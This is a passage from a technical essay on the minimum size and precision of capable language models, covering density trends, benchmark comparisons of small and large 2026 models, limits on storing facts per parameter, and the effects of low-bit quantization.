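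The researchers did this for 29 open models on five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. They then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the highest density reached by each date. The slope was 0.0073 a day, so the highest density doubled every 95 days. A later version covers 51 models released between February 2023 and April 2025. Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"* gives the doubling time in that version as about 3.5 months. At that rate, the number of parameters needed for a given score falls nearly 11-fold a year.

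That is hard to reconcile with the threefold annual fall in price that Gundlach and colleagues found among open-weight models after removing hardware gains. A model with an eleventh of the parameters should cost far less than a third as much to run. The two studies cover different periods and use different tests, but the Densing Law may also overstate the trend. It follows only the best model at each date, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers tune their models to the benchmarks or train on similar questions. The effective sizes are also extrapolated far beyond the reference models that Xiao and colleagues trained. Gemma-2-9B, with a density of about 3, counts as equal to a 27-billion-parameter reference model, but the largest reference model they trained was less than a thirtieth of that size.

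Some of the growth in density also comes from overtraining, which can't continue for long. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, or about 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter version. With the exponents in the worked example, a model trained this way is already 4.4 times smaller than the model that reaches the same loss with the least training compute, and unlimited data would allow only another 1.8-fold reduction. Further gains would have to come from better data, better network designs or better teaching.

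Compressing a model does not reliably make it denser. Xiao and colleagues looked at several models made by distilling a larger model, in some cases after pruning it (removing its less important parts). Only Gemma-2-9B was denser than the model it came from. The others had lost a larger share of their ability than of their size, perhaps because they had not been trained for long enough.

The trend also does not extend to memory for obscure facts. Benjamin and Lawrence re-analysed a set of factual questions put to 96 open models and found that recall at a given model size had not improved between 2023 and April 2026.

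### Small models against larger ones in 2026

Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling in July 2026 and Inkling-Small two weeks later. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) gives scores for both.

| | Inkling-Small | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 276 billion | 975 billion |
| Active parameters | 12 billion | 41 billion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 80.2% | 77.6% |
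| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 89.5% | 87.2% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.1% |
| Toolathlon Verified (using software tools) | 54.4% | 45.5% |
| τ³-Banking (customer service for a bank) | 15.5% | 23.7% |
| SimpleQA Verified (short factual questions) | 20.6% | 43.9% |

Inkling Small is as good as Inkling or better at programming and science, but it answers fewer than half as many factual questions correctly and does much worse at the banking task. *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, gives the two models 40 and 41 points on an index that combines nine tests. The models used about the same number of tokens per task, so the small one needs roughly 3.4 times less arithmetic for a similar overall score.

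That saves money for anyone who was using Inkling, but it is weaker evidence of how small a good model can be. GLM-5.2, with 40 billion active parameters, scored 51 on the same index. Inkling was therefore weak for its size, so a small model could match it without being exceptional.

Alibaba's Qwen models provide a harder test. In April 2026 the company released Qwen3.6-27B, a dense model with 27 billion parameters, and compared it with its earlier flagship, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion. Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen3.6-27B* reports that the smaller model scored 77.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified, against 76.2 for the flagship, and 48.2 on SkillsBench, another test of agents, against 30.0.

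Its successor, Qwen3.8-27B, followed in August and scored 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, and a version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion (Willison, 2026, *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*). The best model of its own generation, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 58 on the same index (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*).

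Comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5 are less precise because the company has not published the model's size. BestHub's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* summarises a test from April 2026 in which Qwen3.5-27B, the predecessor of Qwen3.6-27B, and GPT-5 at its medium reasoning setting both scored 42 points overall. Qwen3.5-27B scored higher than GPT-5 on agent tasks (55 to 46) but lower on a factual test that subtracts points for wrong answers (−42 to −10).

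Total parameter counts make these savings look larger than they are. Qwen3.6-27B has one-fifteenth as many parameters as the old flagship, but it uses all 27 billion for every token, while the flagship uses 17 billion. On a busy server where arithmetic is the limit, Qwen3.6-27B costs about 60 percent more per token. It is cheaper where memory is the limit, as on a laptop or a server with few users. GLM-5.2 has 28 times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but needs about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token.

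Small models may also need more tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* reports that the model used 128 million output tokens on a later version of the index, about a third more than the median for open models of similar size. With reasoning switched off, it used 37.5 million, and its score fell from 20 to 10. Longer reasoning partly makes up for smaller size, so some of the saving from using less chip time per token is lost to generating more tokens.

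### Is there a minimum size for reasoning and agency?

Epoch AI warns that very small models may never be strong general agents, but gives no number or data. Inkling-Small's poor result on the banking task is weak support for this warning, because it probably reflects the model's training more than its size. In Artificial Analysis' tests, Qwen3.8-27B scored 48.0 percent on τ³-Banking, twice Inkling's score with 36 times fewer parameters. The best model on this test in August, Qwen3.8-Max, scored 51.3 percent.

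Epoch AI was also concerned that distilled models are brittle outside benchmarks. Easier tests can hide a gap between models. In scores published by Alibaba's Qwen team, Qwen3.8-27B trails Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by two points on GPQA Diamond (89.2 to 91.3 percent) and by nine on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions (30.8 to 40.0 percent).

When Artificial Analysis replaced several tests in its index with harder ones, the score of Qwen3.8-27B fell from 52 to 20. This drop is weaker evidence of brittleness than it seems, because large models lost points too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, fell from 53 to 36 on an intermediate version of the index. Because the two new scores come from different versions, they can't be used to tell which model lost more. A better test of brittleness would compare distilled and ordinarily trained models of the same size on new tasks.

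Theory provides a firmer limit, but only on what a model can do in a single pass. Each layer of a network can use only the results of earlier layers. Qwen3.8-27B has 64 layers, so it can do only a fixed number of steps in sequence before it produces a token. Wider layers allow more work in parallel but don't add steps. Some long calculations can be shortened by working in parallel. To add a thousand numbers, for example, one can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on, finishing in ten rounds. Complexity theorists believe that other problems can't be shortened this way. If they are right, a network with a fixed number of layers can't solve long enough versions of those problems in one pass.

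A model can get around this by writing down intermediate results and reading them back, but this uses more tokens. Epoch AI notes that models are quickly getting better at solving problems in a single pass, which would save those tokens, but that this may require larger models.

A small model can still be deep, however. Inkling-Small has ten times as many parameters as Qwen3.8-27B but only 42 layers. A looped transformer adds depth without adding parameters by running each token through the same layers several times. Thinking Machines Lab released a looped transformer, Inkling 2 Mini, in November 2026, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that no model with as few active parameters scored higher. Looping saves memory but not arithmetic, because every extra pass takes as many multiplications as the one before.

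The best argument that models can still get much smaller without losing abilities is how quickly models of the same size have improved. According to the AI cloud company Qubrid, Qwen3.6-27B scored 38 on the index in April, and Qwen3.8-27B, which also has 27 billion parameters, scored 52 in August. In the Qwen team's own tests, the success rate rose from 13.3 to 42.2 percent on DeepSWE, a programming benchmark for agents, and from 63.9 to 84.3 percent on OSWorld-Verified, which tests whether a model can operate a computer.

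These gains undermine any estimate of a minimum model size that is based only on the best current models. They don't rule out a minimum, though, and the lack of progress on obscure facts suggests that at least one ability depends on size. The Qwen scores on agent work show no such plateau yet.

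## How much of a model is facts that cannot be compressed?

Small models have caught up with larger ones on many tests, but not in their recall of obscure facts. This is because a model has to store such facts in its weights if it can't look them up. It can work out that 17 × 23 is 391, but it can't derive the year a particular bridge opened from arithmetic or language.

Information theory gives the size of such a fact. If the bridge could have opened in any of about 500 years, the right one takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, to specify. A hundred such facts can turn out in 2⁹⁰⁰ ways. A model that is right in every case needs at least 2⁹⁰⁰ possible settings of its weights, which means at least 900 bits of weights. In general,

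parameters needed ≥ F / c

where F is the total number of bits in the facts and c is the number of bits of fact that one parameter can hold. Mathematics guarantees only that c is no larger than the number of bits in the parameter itself, so at most 8 for an 8-bit weight. How close real models come to that limit is a matter for experiment.

### Two bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured c with biographies of invented people. Each person had a gender, a date of birth, a birth city, a university, a subject and an employer, all chosen at random so that no model could predict them. Specifying one of 263 employers takes about 8 bits, and specifying one of 67,200 dates of birth takes about 16. The whole biography, without the name, takes 47.6 bits.

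The facts about 20 million such people amount to 952 million bits. A model with 8-bit weights provably needs at least 119 million parameters to store them. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li found in practice, it needs 476 million, four times as many.

The researchers trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters on English versions of the biographies and calculated how many bits each model had stored from the probabilities it gave to the right answers. A model that gives the right employer a 50 percent chance, instead of the 1 in 263 chance of a random guess, has stored about 7 of the 8 bits needed to identify the employer. When training presented each fact 1,000 times, the best models at each size stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. Depth, width and the type of network made little difference.

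Showing the model each fact fewer times, or adding irrelevant text, reduced capacity more. With only 100 presentations of each fact, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven-eighths of the training text described other people, who each appeared too rarely for the model to learn about them, it stored only one-twentieth as much about the people it was meant to learn about, again with 100 presentations of each fact. Marking the useful text with a special token, much as a web address marks a page from Wikipedia, reduced the loss to a factor of two.

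Converting the trained weights from 16 bits to 8 did not reduce the model's capacity for facts, but converting them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. One gigabyte can therefore hold 1 billion parameters with 2 billion bits of facts at 8 bits per weight, or 2 billion parameters with 1.4 billion bits of facts at 4 bits per weight. *Linger and Lose* (2026) reports no measurable capacity below 4 bits with the conversion methods it covers. Fluent writing can hide the loss. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily compressed small models still write rare words they can no longer define. Better ways of storing weights in few bits may avoid some of this loss.

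### Why random strings give a higher figure

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found that models could memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. They then calculated how many fewer bits it would take to write down the strings with the trained model's help than without it, and counted that saving as the amount memorized. As the dataset grew, this amount rose and then levelled off, at an average of 3.51 bits per parameter for 16-bit training and 3.83 for 32-bit. Doubling the precision added only 9 percent.

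The two experiments measured different things. Morris and colleagues counted any improvement in predicting the next random token, and their models had no language to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li counted only names and attributes, which their models had to pick out of varied English sentences. They also confirmed that, after some further training, the models could use most of this knowledge to answer questions. But when each person's biography had only one fixed wording, models could memorize the text yet answer almost no questions about it.

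Even the figure for random data depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) adapted the method of Morris and colleagues to two-layer models that learned one random label for each short input, and measured only 0.785 bits per parameter. For facts in text, 2 bits is the more relevant figure. If better training could raise it to 3.6, the same facts would fit in 1.8 times fewer parameters. The proved limit for 8-bit weights allows a fourfold reduction in parameters, but no known training method comes close.

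### Testing real models with obscure questions

Real training data is far messier than invented biographies. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested whether the same limit appears in released models. Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, wrote 1,400 questions with the help of AI agents and public databases. A typical question asks for the founding year of a little-known university or the research field of a named computer scientist.

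Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 by testing six models of increasing size. For instance, Qwen3-235B answered the fourth-tier questions correctly, but Qwen3-32B did not. None of the six models could answer the seventh-tier questions.

Li published the work in April 2026 and later revised it. The revised version relates the scores of 93 open models to their sizes, which range from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 percentage points to the score. By that rule, going from a trillion parameters to 27 billion would lower the score by about 25 points.

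To look for progress over time, Li fitted the scores of 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026 with

score = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + d × months

The coefficient d, which measures the monthly gain in recall at a fixed model size, was 0.0013, or 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −0.0004 to 0.0033. If the Densing Law held for obscure facts, d would be 0.0129.

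Although d is indistinguishable from zero, the result does not rule out some progress. Dividing d by the fitted b of 0.149 converts it into a change in model size. At the central estimate, a model with the same recall could be about 20 percent smaller each year, and at the top of the interval it could be almost half the size. The Densing Law implies an 11-fold reduction a year.

Li ran the same regression on published scores for other tests. For models of a fixed size, scores rose by about 2 percentage points a month on GPQA Diamond but by only 0.03 on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge. The SimpleQA figure comes from only ten models, but it is consistent with the result from Li's own questions.

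### Which results survived criticism

Li also used the questions to estimate the size of closed models, but those estimates have proved unreliable. The April version put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Benjamin and Lawrence found that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Fixing both problems lowered their estimate for GPT-5.5 to 1.5 trillion, but they did not trust that number either. In a comment on their post, *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, Li agreed that the method could not yet size closed models reliably and said that agents had produced the whole project in about four days.

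The revision drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and gives ranges instead of single numbers. Its 90 percent range extends about 3.2-fold in each direction, so an estimate of 1 trillion parameters has a range of 310 billion to 3.2 trillion. For GPT-5.5, the range is 1.5 to 15 trillion. Refusals add further error, because a model that declines to answer gets the same score as one that doesn't contain the fact.

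The flat trend over time is much more robust. Benjamin and Lawrence still found it after accounting for differences between developers and model families and after changing the scoring rule. Finding it under both scoring rules also helps to rule out refusals as the explanation. If newer models refuse more often, Li's revised scoring could hide a real gain in knowledge. But the original scoring subtracted a point for a wrong answer and nothing for a refusal, so more caution would have raised newer models' scores.

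The trend can't show whether models have run out of room for facts. Developers have little commercial reason to teach a model the founding dates of minor colleges, so recall might have stayed flat even if models could store more. The controlled experiments make a storage limit plausible, but a test of 1,400 questions cannot show how many bits a particular model holds.

### Total parameters, not active ones

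Facts take up space in a network, but a model needs only a few of them for any one token, so a mixture-of-experts model can store facts in experts that are idle for most tokens. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a network with 32 experts that used 8.8 percent of its parameters per token. A dense network stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge per parameter.

Li's data are consistent with this. Among 41 mixture-of-experts models, total size explains 67 percent of the variation in scores and active size explains 41 percent. Benjamin and Lawrence point out that this exaggerates the difference, because most of the models have similar active sizes, between 10 and 40 billion parameters. Their other comparisons still showed that a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalls facts about as well as a dense model of that size.

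The limit on facts is therefore mainly a limit on memory, and hardly one on arithmetic. It matters most where batches are small.

### Looking facts up

A model with a search tool does not have to store every fact it uses. Li cites work by Mallen and colleagues in which retrieval supplied little-known facts that models failed to recall. But each search adds text that the model must process.

Suppose a developer replaces a dense model of 54 billion parameters with one of 27 billion and gives it a search tool. On a task of 100,000 tokens, the switch saves enough arithmetic for the small model to process another 100,000. If each search returns 5,000 tokens, 20 searches use up the saving. In practice, it takes fewer searches to break even, because the results also enlarge the KV cache. An agent can limit that growth by replacing each page with a short note.

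Searching also takes time. If each search takes one second, 20 searches in a row add 20 seconds to the task. The chips can work on other requests in the meantime, so the delay matters more to the user than to the provider.

The harder problem is getting a model to search when it needs to. A model that has never encountered a statistical method won't look it up when that method would solve the problem, so the weights have to hold enough knowledge for the model to find the rest.

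### Keeping facts in cheaper memory

Another approach keeps the parameters but moves them out of the expensive memory next to the processor. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. At certain layers, the model uses a fixed formula to convert the last two or three tokens of the text into row numbers, then reads those rows from a very large table of values learned in training. A gate compares these values with the model's current state and suppresses any that do not fit the context.

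The row numbers depend only on the text, so the server can compute which rows are needed before the model reaches that layer and fetch them from ordinary server memory while the chip is busy with earlier layers. Cheng and colleagues moved a 100-billion-parameter table out of GPU memory this way, with less than 3 percent overhead and no extra tokens. *Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (2026) proposes keeping the table in a shared pool of memory to reduce hardware costs further.

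The counting argument still applies to Engram, because the entries in its table are parameters too. Engram makes each entry cheaper to store, but it may hold fewer bits of fact per parameter than an ordinary network, since different phrases can share a row and two or three tokens are often too few to identify a fact.

A table can't replace the rest of the network either. Cheng and colleagues held total size and arithmetic constant and varied the split of inactive parameters between the table and the experts. Predictions were best with 20 to 25 percent of those parameters in the table, and putting most of them there hurt performance on tasks that need reasoning. At 27 billion parameters, the mixed design beat a pure mixture of experts by 3.4 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and by 5.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. The researchers attribute the gains to the early layers no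 longer having to piece together common names and phrases, which leaves more of the network free for reasoning.

### How many facts does an AI researcher need?

A lab could also train a specialist that never learns about bridges and minor colleges. This adds no tokens or delay to a task, and the experiments with irrelevant text suggest that narrower training data could help the model retain what matters. However, each specialist needs a separate training run and performs worse outside its field. Splitting requests among specialists also makes it harder to fill batches. A dense model on an H100 needs a batch of about 300 whatever its size, so ten specialists need 3,000 simultaneous requests to run as efficiently as one general model does with 300. A lab running thousands of copies of the same automated researcher could easily fill the batches.

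The specialist's minimum size depends on how many facts it has to store. The first two rows below are guesses that allow 20 bits per fact, enough to pick out one of a million possibilities. The last row uses Allen-Zhu and Li's rough estimate.

| Knowledge | Bits | Parameters at 2 bits each | Parameters at 1 bit each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 papers, 100 facts from each | 200 million | 100 million | 200 million |
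| 1 million papers, 1,000 facts from each | 20 billion | 10 billion | 20 billion |
| English Wikipedia and textbooks | under 14 billion | under 7 billion | under 14 billion |

Even the million papers would fit in a model with 27 billion parameters, but if each parameter stored 1 bit, only 7 billion would be left for language and reasoning. In a sparse model, most of this storage would add nothing to the arithmetic per token.

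Teaching the model all these facts may be harder than storing them. A million papers with 1,000 facts each make a billion facts. If stating a fact takes ten tokens, presenting each one 1,000 times takes 10 trillion tokens, two-thirds of what Meta used to train Llama 3. Presenting each one only 100 times takes 1 trillion tokens but doubles the parameters needed. Few papers are mentioned even 100 times on the web, so the developer would have to generate most of the repetitions. Allen-Zhu and Li found that this works. When they had a language model rewrite each biography 40 times, the model trained on the rewrites still had a capacity close to 2 bits per parameter.

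A model would still lack recent work. On average, models recognized 7 percent of the computer scientists in Li's questions who had fewer than 100 citations, and 59 percent of those who had 10,000 or more. A researcher at the frontier of a field relies heavily on new papers with few citations, so an automated researcher would need to search for them, however large its model was.

The table also leaves out knowledge that is hard to write down as separate facts, such as a sense of which experiments tend to fail. That sense may compress as well as other reasoning does if it comes from general principles, but the minimum size is higher if it comes from remembering thousands of particular cases. Inkling-Small fixes software bugs as well as Inkling does, despite scoring less than half as high on factual questions, which favours the first possibility. But a bug report comes with the code that the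 model needs to read, whereas choosing a research direction depends much more on what the researcher already knows.

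## How few bits per weight are enough?

A developer who can't remove any more weights from a model can still quantize it, storing each weight in fewer bits. Developers have long trained models with 16 bits per weight and often cut this to 8 to run them. Some of the largest open models are now released with about 4, and researchers have trained smaller models with 1 or 2.

### How quantization works

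A 4-bit number can take only 16 values. To quantize a group of weights, the software chooses a scale, divides each weight by it and rounds the result to the nearest allowed level. Suppose the levels are the whole numbers from −7 to 7 and the largest weight in the group is 0.70. The scale is then 0.10, and a weight of 0.23 becomes level 2, which the chip later converts back to 0.20.

One unusually large weight, an outlier, can ruin this. If the largest weight is 7.0, the scale rises to 1.0 and every weight smaller than 0.5 is rounded to zero. Most formats therefore split the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale, so that an outlier affects only the weights in its block. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) uses a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights, which adds a quarter of a bit per weight. Nvidia's NVFP4 format uses an 8-bit scale for every 16 weights, which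 brings its 4-bit weights to 4.5 bits each.

A uniform format spaces the levels evenly, while a k-means format places them to minimize the average squared error for the actual weights. Ternary models allow only the weights −1, 0 and 1, which takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per weight.

Post-training quantization rounds the weights of a finished model. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds them a column at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to cancel as much of the error in the layer's output as possible. This takes little compute but works badly at very low precision. In quantization-aware training, the model computes its predictions with rounded weights while the optimizer updates a precise copy of them. Rounding has no useful gradient, so the optimizer applies the gradient for the rounded weights directly to the precise copy. The weights eventually settle on values that still work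 after rounding, but this requires a long stretch of full training.

Quantizing only the weights reduces memory traffic but not arithmetic, because the chip expands each weight to 16 bits before multiplying. GPUs have faster circuits for low-precision numbers, but these need both inputs in the same format, so the activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, must be rounded too. *High-Rate Quantized Matrix Multiplication II* (2026) points out that software can spend hours rounding the weights because it does so only once, but it has to round activations for every token as the model runs.

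### The smallest possible rounding error

Information theory sets a limit on how accurate any rounding method can be. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with variance σ², and each gets R bits on average, the smallest possible mean squared error is

D = σ² · 2^(−2R)

Each bit removed therefore quadruples the minimum error, which is 0.4 percent of the variance at 4 bits, 1.6 percent at 3, 6 percent at 2 and 25 percent at 1. The formula is a fair approximation for real weights, which start as Gaussian random numbers and stay roughly Gaussian through training.

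In practice, the error that matters is in a layer's output, which also depends on the layer's inputs. In *WaterSIC*, Lifar, Savkin and colleagues (2026) derived the limit for this case and found the same fourfold increase in error for each bit removed, as long as the errors are small. They proved that GPTQ can fall short of the limit by any amount. Their method gives more bits to columns whose inputs are hard to predict from the other inputs, and comes within 0.255 bits per weight of the limit. Better rounding of a single layer could therefore save at most another quarter of a bit per weight for the same error, or about 6 percent of the memory at 4 bits.

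They tested their method on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and compared the results with those an earlier study published for simpler methods. The table gives the perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The original model's perplexity is 9.73.

| Method | 4.125 bits | 3.125 bits | 2.125 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to the nearest level | 10.30 | 16.30 | 20 billion |
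| GPTQ | 10.10 | 12.77 | 57.51 |
| WaterSIC | 9.79 | 10.03 | 11.37 |
| WaterSIC with tuned scales | 9.67 | 9.73 | 10.18 |

At 2 bits, whether the model works at all depends on the method. The method in the last row of the table keeps the rounded weights but trains the scales of each row and column of weights, which lowers the perplexity further. Tuning also improves the model's general fit to text, so the result at 4 bits can be better than the original. Quantization hurt a smaller model, Llama-3.2-1B, much more. With tuned scales, its perplexity rose from 9.76 before quantization to 9.91 at 4 bits, 10.45 at 3, 13.59 at 2 and 30.47 at 1.

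The Gaussian limit helps explain why the damage grows so fast below 3 bits, but it does not set a minimum number of bits, because it applies only to how closely one can copy a particular set of weights. Quantization-aware training can find different weights that do the same job and lose less when rounded.

### Does longer training make quantization harder?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, proposed that a model with imprecise weights behaves like a smaller model with precise ones. They took the usual formula for loss and replaced the number of parameters N with

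effective parameters = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

where P is the number of bits per weight during training and γ is a constant that they estimated from experiments. With γ at 3.3, close to the value in a later study, a model with 4.25 bits per weight is worth 72 percent of its parameters and one with 1.25 bits is worth 31 percent. Quantizing the activations and the KV cache as well brings in two more factors of the same form, and all three multiply.

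For models quantized after training, they found a different pattern:

added loss = C · (D^a / N^b) · e^(−P/c)

Here D is the number of training tokens, and C, a, b and c are fitted constants. Because a and b are nearly equal, the added loss depends mainly on the number of tokens per parameter. With more data, the ordinary loss falls more and more slowly while the added loss keeps growing, so past some point longer training makes the quantized model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error destroys more of it. Their study used 465 training runs, mostly with models of 30 to 220 million parameters and at most 26 billion tokens, and checked its predictions on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters.

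Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints, or snapshots of models at different stages of training. The models had 160 million to 12 billion parameters and up to 206 billion tokens of training. The results fit

added loss = 0.017 · D^0.53 / (N^0.23 · P^5.5)

By this formula, doubling the training data increases the damage by 44 percent, going from 4 bits to 3 increases it almost fivefold, and making the model ten times larger reduces it by 41 percent. Ouyang and colleagues extrapolated to 100 trillion training tokens and predicted severe damage at 2 and 3 bits. If they were right, developers would have to choose between overtraining a small model and quantizing it heavily.

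However, the formula seems to overstate the damage in long training runs. For a model of 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, as Meta's Llama 3 was, it predicts an added loss of about 0.34 at 4.125 bits. The GPTQ result for Qwen3-8B in the table corresponds to an added loss of only 0.04, which the formula would predict after training on about 220 billion tokens.

Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, offer an explanation based on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the weights. Developers usually reduce it towards the end of training. In SmolLM3, an open model with 3 billion parameters, the damage from 4-bit quantization stayed roughly constant over about 10 trillion tokens, then rose sharply as the learning rate fell. The researchers also trained a model with 160 million parameters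 on between 12 and 100 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate at the end of each run, and the damage was about the same every time.

They then repeated part of Kumar and colleagues' experiment with a learning rate that stayed constant for most of the run. As the training data increased, the damage from quantization grew more slowly than in the original experiment for a model of 70 million parameters, and did not grow at all for one of 160 million. Using a higher learning rate, or averaging the weights of several checkpoints, made models easier to quantize. A developer can therefore avoid much of the damage that the earlier studies attributed to data by changing how the model is trained.

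Training length may still matter when quantization is part of training from the start. In *Mapping the Schedule × Bit-Width Boundary in Sub-100M Quantisation-Aware Training*, Thomassen (2026) trained a 30-million-parameter model nine times longer while keeping the shape of the learning-rate schedule fixed. The penalty for using 6-bit weights roughly doubled but was still tiny, at less than a hundredth of a bit per byte of text. At 4 bits, the penalty in models of this kind was about ten times that at 6 bits. These results are weak evidence about trillion-parameter models, but they are evidence that the effect of training length isn't only a matter of learning rates.

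### The best number of bits for a fixed amount of memory

A developer with a fixed amount of memory can fit more parameters into it by storing each one in fewer bits, which makes each less precise. Dremov, Grangier and colleagues studied this tradeoff at Apple with 757 training runs (*Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training*, 2026). Their models had 86 to 759 million parameters and were trained on up to 1.4 trillion tokens. They also checked one of their predictions at 2.2 billion parameters.

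Each run began at full precision and switched to quantized weights partway through. The best share of training to spend on quantized weights was about

share = e^(−6.73 / ln S)

where S is the number of training tokens per byte of weights. At 4 bits, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter should spend 16 percent of its training this way, and one trained on 1,900, like the smaller Llama 3, should spend 44 percent. An earlier study, ParetoQ, had recommended about 10 percent. For a 1-bit model, sticking to 10 percent can waste up to half of the training, so some of the poor results at very low precision may come from a bad schedule.

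Dremov and colleagues found that, for a fixed amount of memory, the best number of bits per weight falls as the training budget grows. Using fewer bits leaves room for more parameters, and a well-trained model gains more from the extra parameters than it loses from the lower precision. Larger models also tolerated fewer bits. These results appear to contradict Kumar and colleagues because they held the number of parameters constant instead of memory. With the number of parameters fixed, Dremov and colleagues also found that longer training requires more bits to match the unquantized model.

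Maskey and colleagues went further down. They trained models with 0.8 to 3.9 billion parameters on up to 50 billion tokens and fitted the effective-parameter formula again. Since memory is N · P, the effective parameters per bit of memory are

(1 − e^(−P/γ)) / P

This value keeps rising as P falls, so the best precision under the formula is the lowest that can be trained stably. But the model's input and output tables stay at 16 bits and take up more memory as the model grows. When these tables were counted in a memory budget of 8 gigabytes, the best choice was 2 bits for a uniform format and 1 bit for a k-means format.

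To test the prediction, they trained three models for longer, on 150 billion tokens each. All three take up just under 8 gigabytes.

| | 4 billion parameters, 16 bits | 12 billion, 4 bits | 31 billion, 1 bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (broad knowledge) | 33.2% | 50.9% | 51.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 27.9% | 48.5% | 45.3% |
| HumanEval Instruct (programming) | 26.2% | 36.0% | 42.7% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 51.2% | 63.5% | 62.7% |

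Both low-precision models are far better than the 16-bit one, but 1 bit has only a small advantage over 4, mostly in programming. The 31-billion-parameter model also took about 2.7 times as much computing power to train as the 12-billion one. It was heavily undertrained, with only five training tokens per parameter, and earlier studies found that low precision does the least harm to undertrained models. We don't know whether the advantage would remain after a full-length training run. Apple's results suggest that it could even grow, but they come from much smaller models.

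Other estimates of the best precision differ widely. Kumar and colleagues' analysis pointed to about 6 bits, according to Maskey and colleagues. Lifar and colleagues cite one study that puts the best precision slightly above 3 bits and another, ParetoQ, that puts it below 2. Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in method, since the higher estimates tend to rely on simpler formats or on rounding after training. So far, each apparent lower limit has been specific to a particular method, and better methods have lowered it.

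### What large models use today

Developers of large open models have already made most of the saving available from going from 16 bits to 4. *Kimi K2.6*, Moonshot AI's model card for the trillion-parameter model in the worked example, lists 4-bit weights as the native format. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company, reports that Moonshot used quantization-aware training and that the model takes up about 594 gigabytes, which is 4.75 bits per parameter, or about a fifth more than the example assumed. DeepSeek V4 Pro also comes with 4-bit experts, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 GGUF* gives an average of 4.33 bits per weight for the whole model. Converting that model to 8 bits nearly doubles the file size and recovers none of the lost precision. Any estimate of the further saving possible for these models therefore has to start from 4 bits.

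Four-bit weights seem to reduce accuracy only slightly, even without special training. In July 2025 Fernanda24, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, tested a 4-bit version of the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder on 225 programming tasks. It solved 137, two fewer than the 16-bit model's score implies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Models trained with fewer than 4 bits per weight have far fewer parameters than Kimi K2.6. Microsoft's BitNet b1.58 made ternary weights popular in 2024, and its best-known successor has 2 billion parameters. *Baseline Shape Decides the Verdict* (2026) describes later ternary models of up to 3.9 billion parameters and low-bit models of up to 8 billion. The largest such model that *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs* (2026) cites is Maple, with 20 billion parameters in total and 1 billion active. Kimi K2.6 has 50 times as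 many in total.

For larger models, most of the evidence below 4 bits comes from quantizing models that have already been trained. The table gives average scores for two mixture-of-experts models with 47 and 16 billion parameters, from *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) and *GEMQ* (2026). Both methods give more bits to the experts that matter most, so the bit counts are averages per expert weight. The two rows use different sets of tests.

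| | 16 bits | 2.5 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 72.7% | 68.4% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 64.2% | 60.7% | 53.8% |

Quantizing every expert to 2 bits per weight can sharply lower a model's scores. *Bandwidth-Efficient Adaptive Mixture-of-Experts via Low-Rank Compensation* (2025) reports that plain GPTQ at 2 bits cut Mixtral-8x22B's average score from 72.6 to 37.1 percent.

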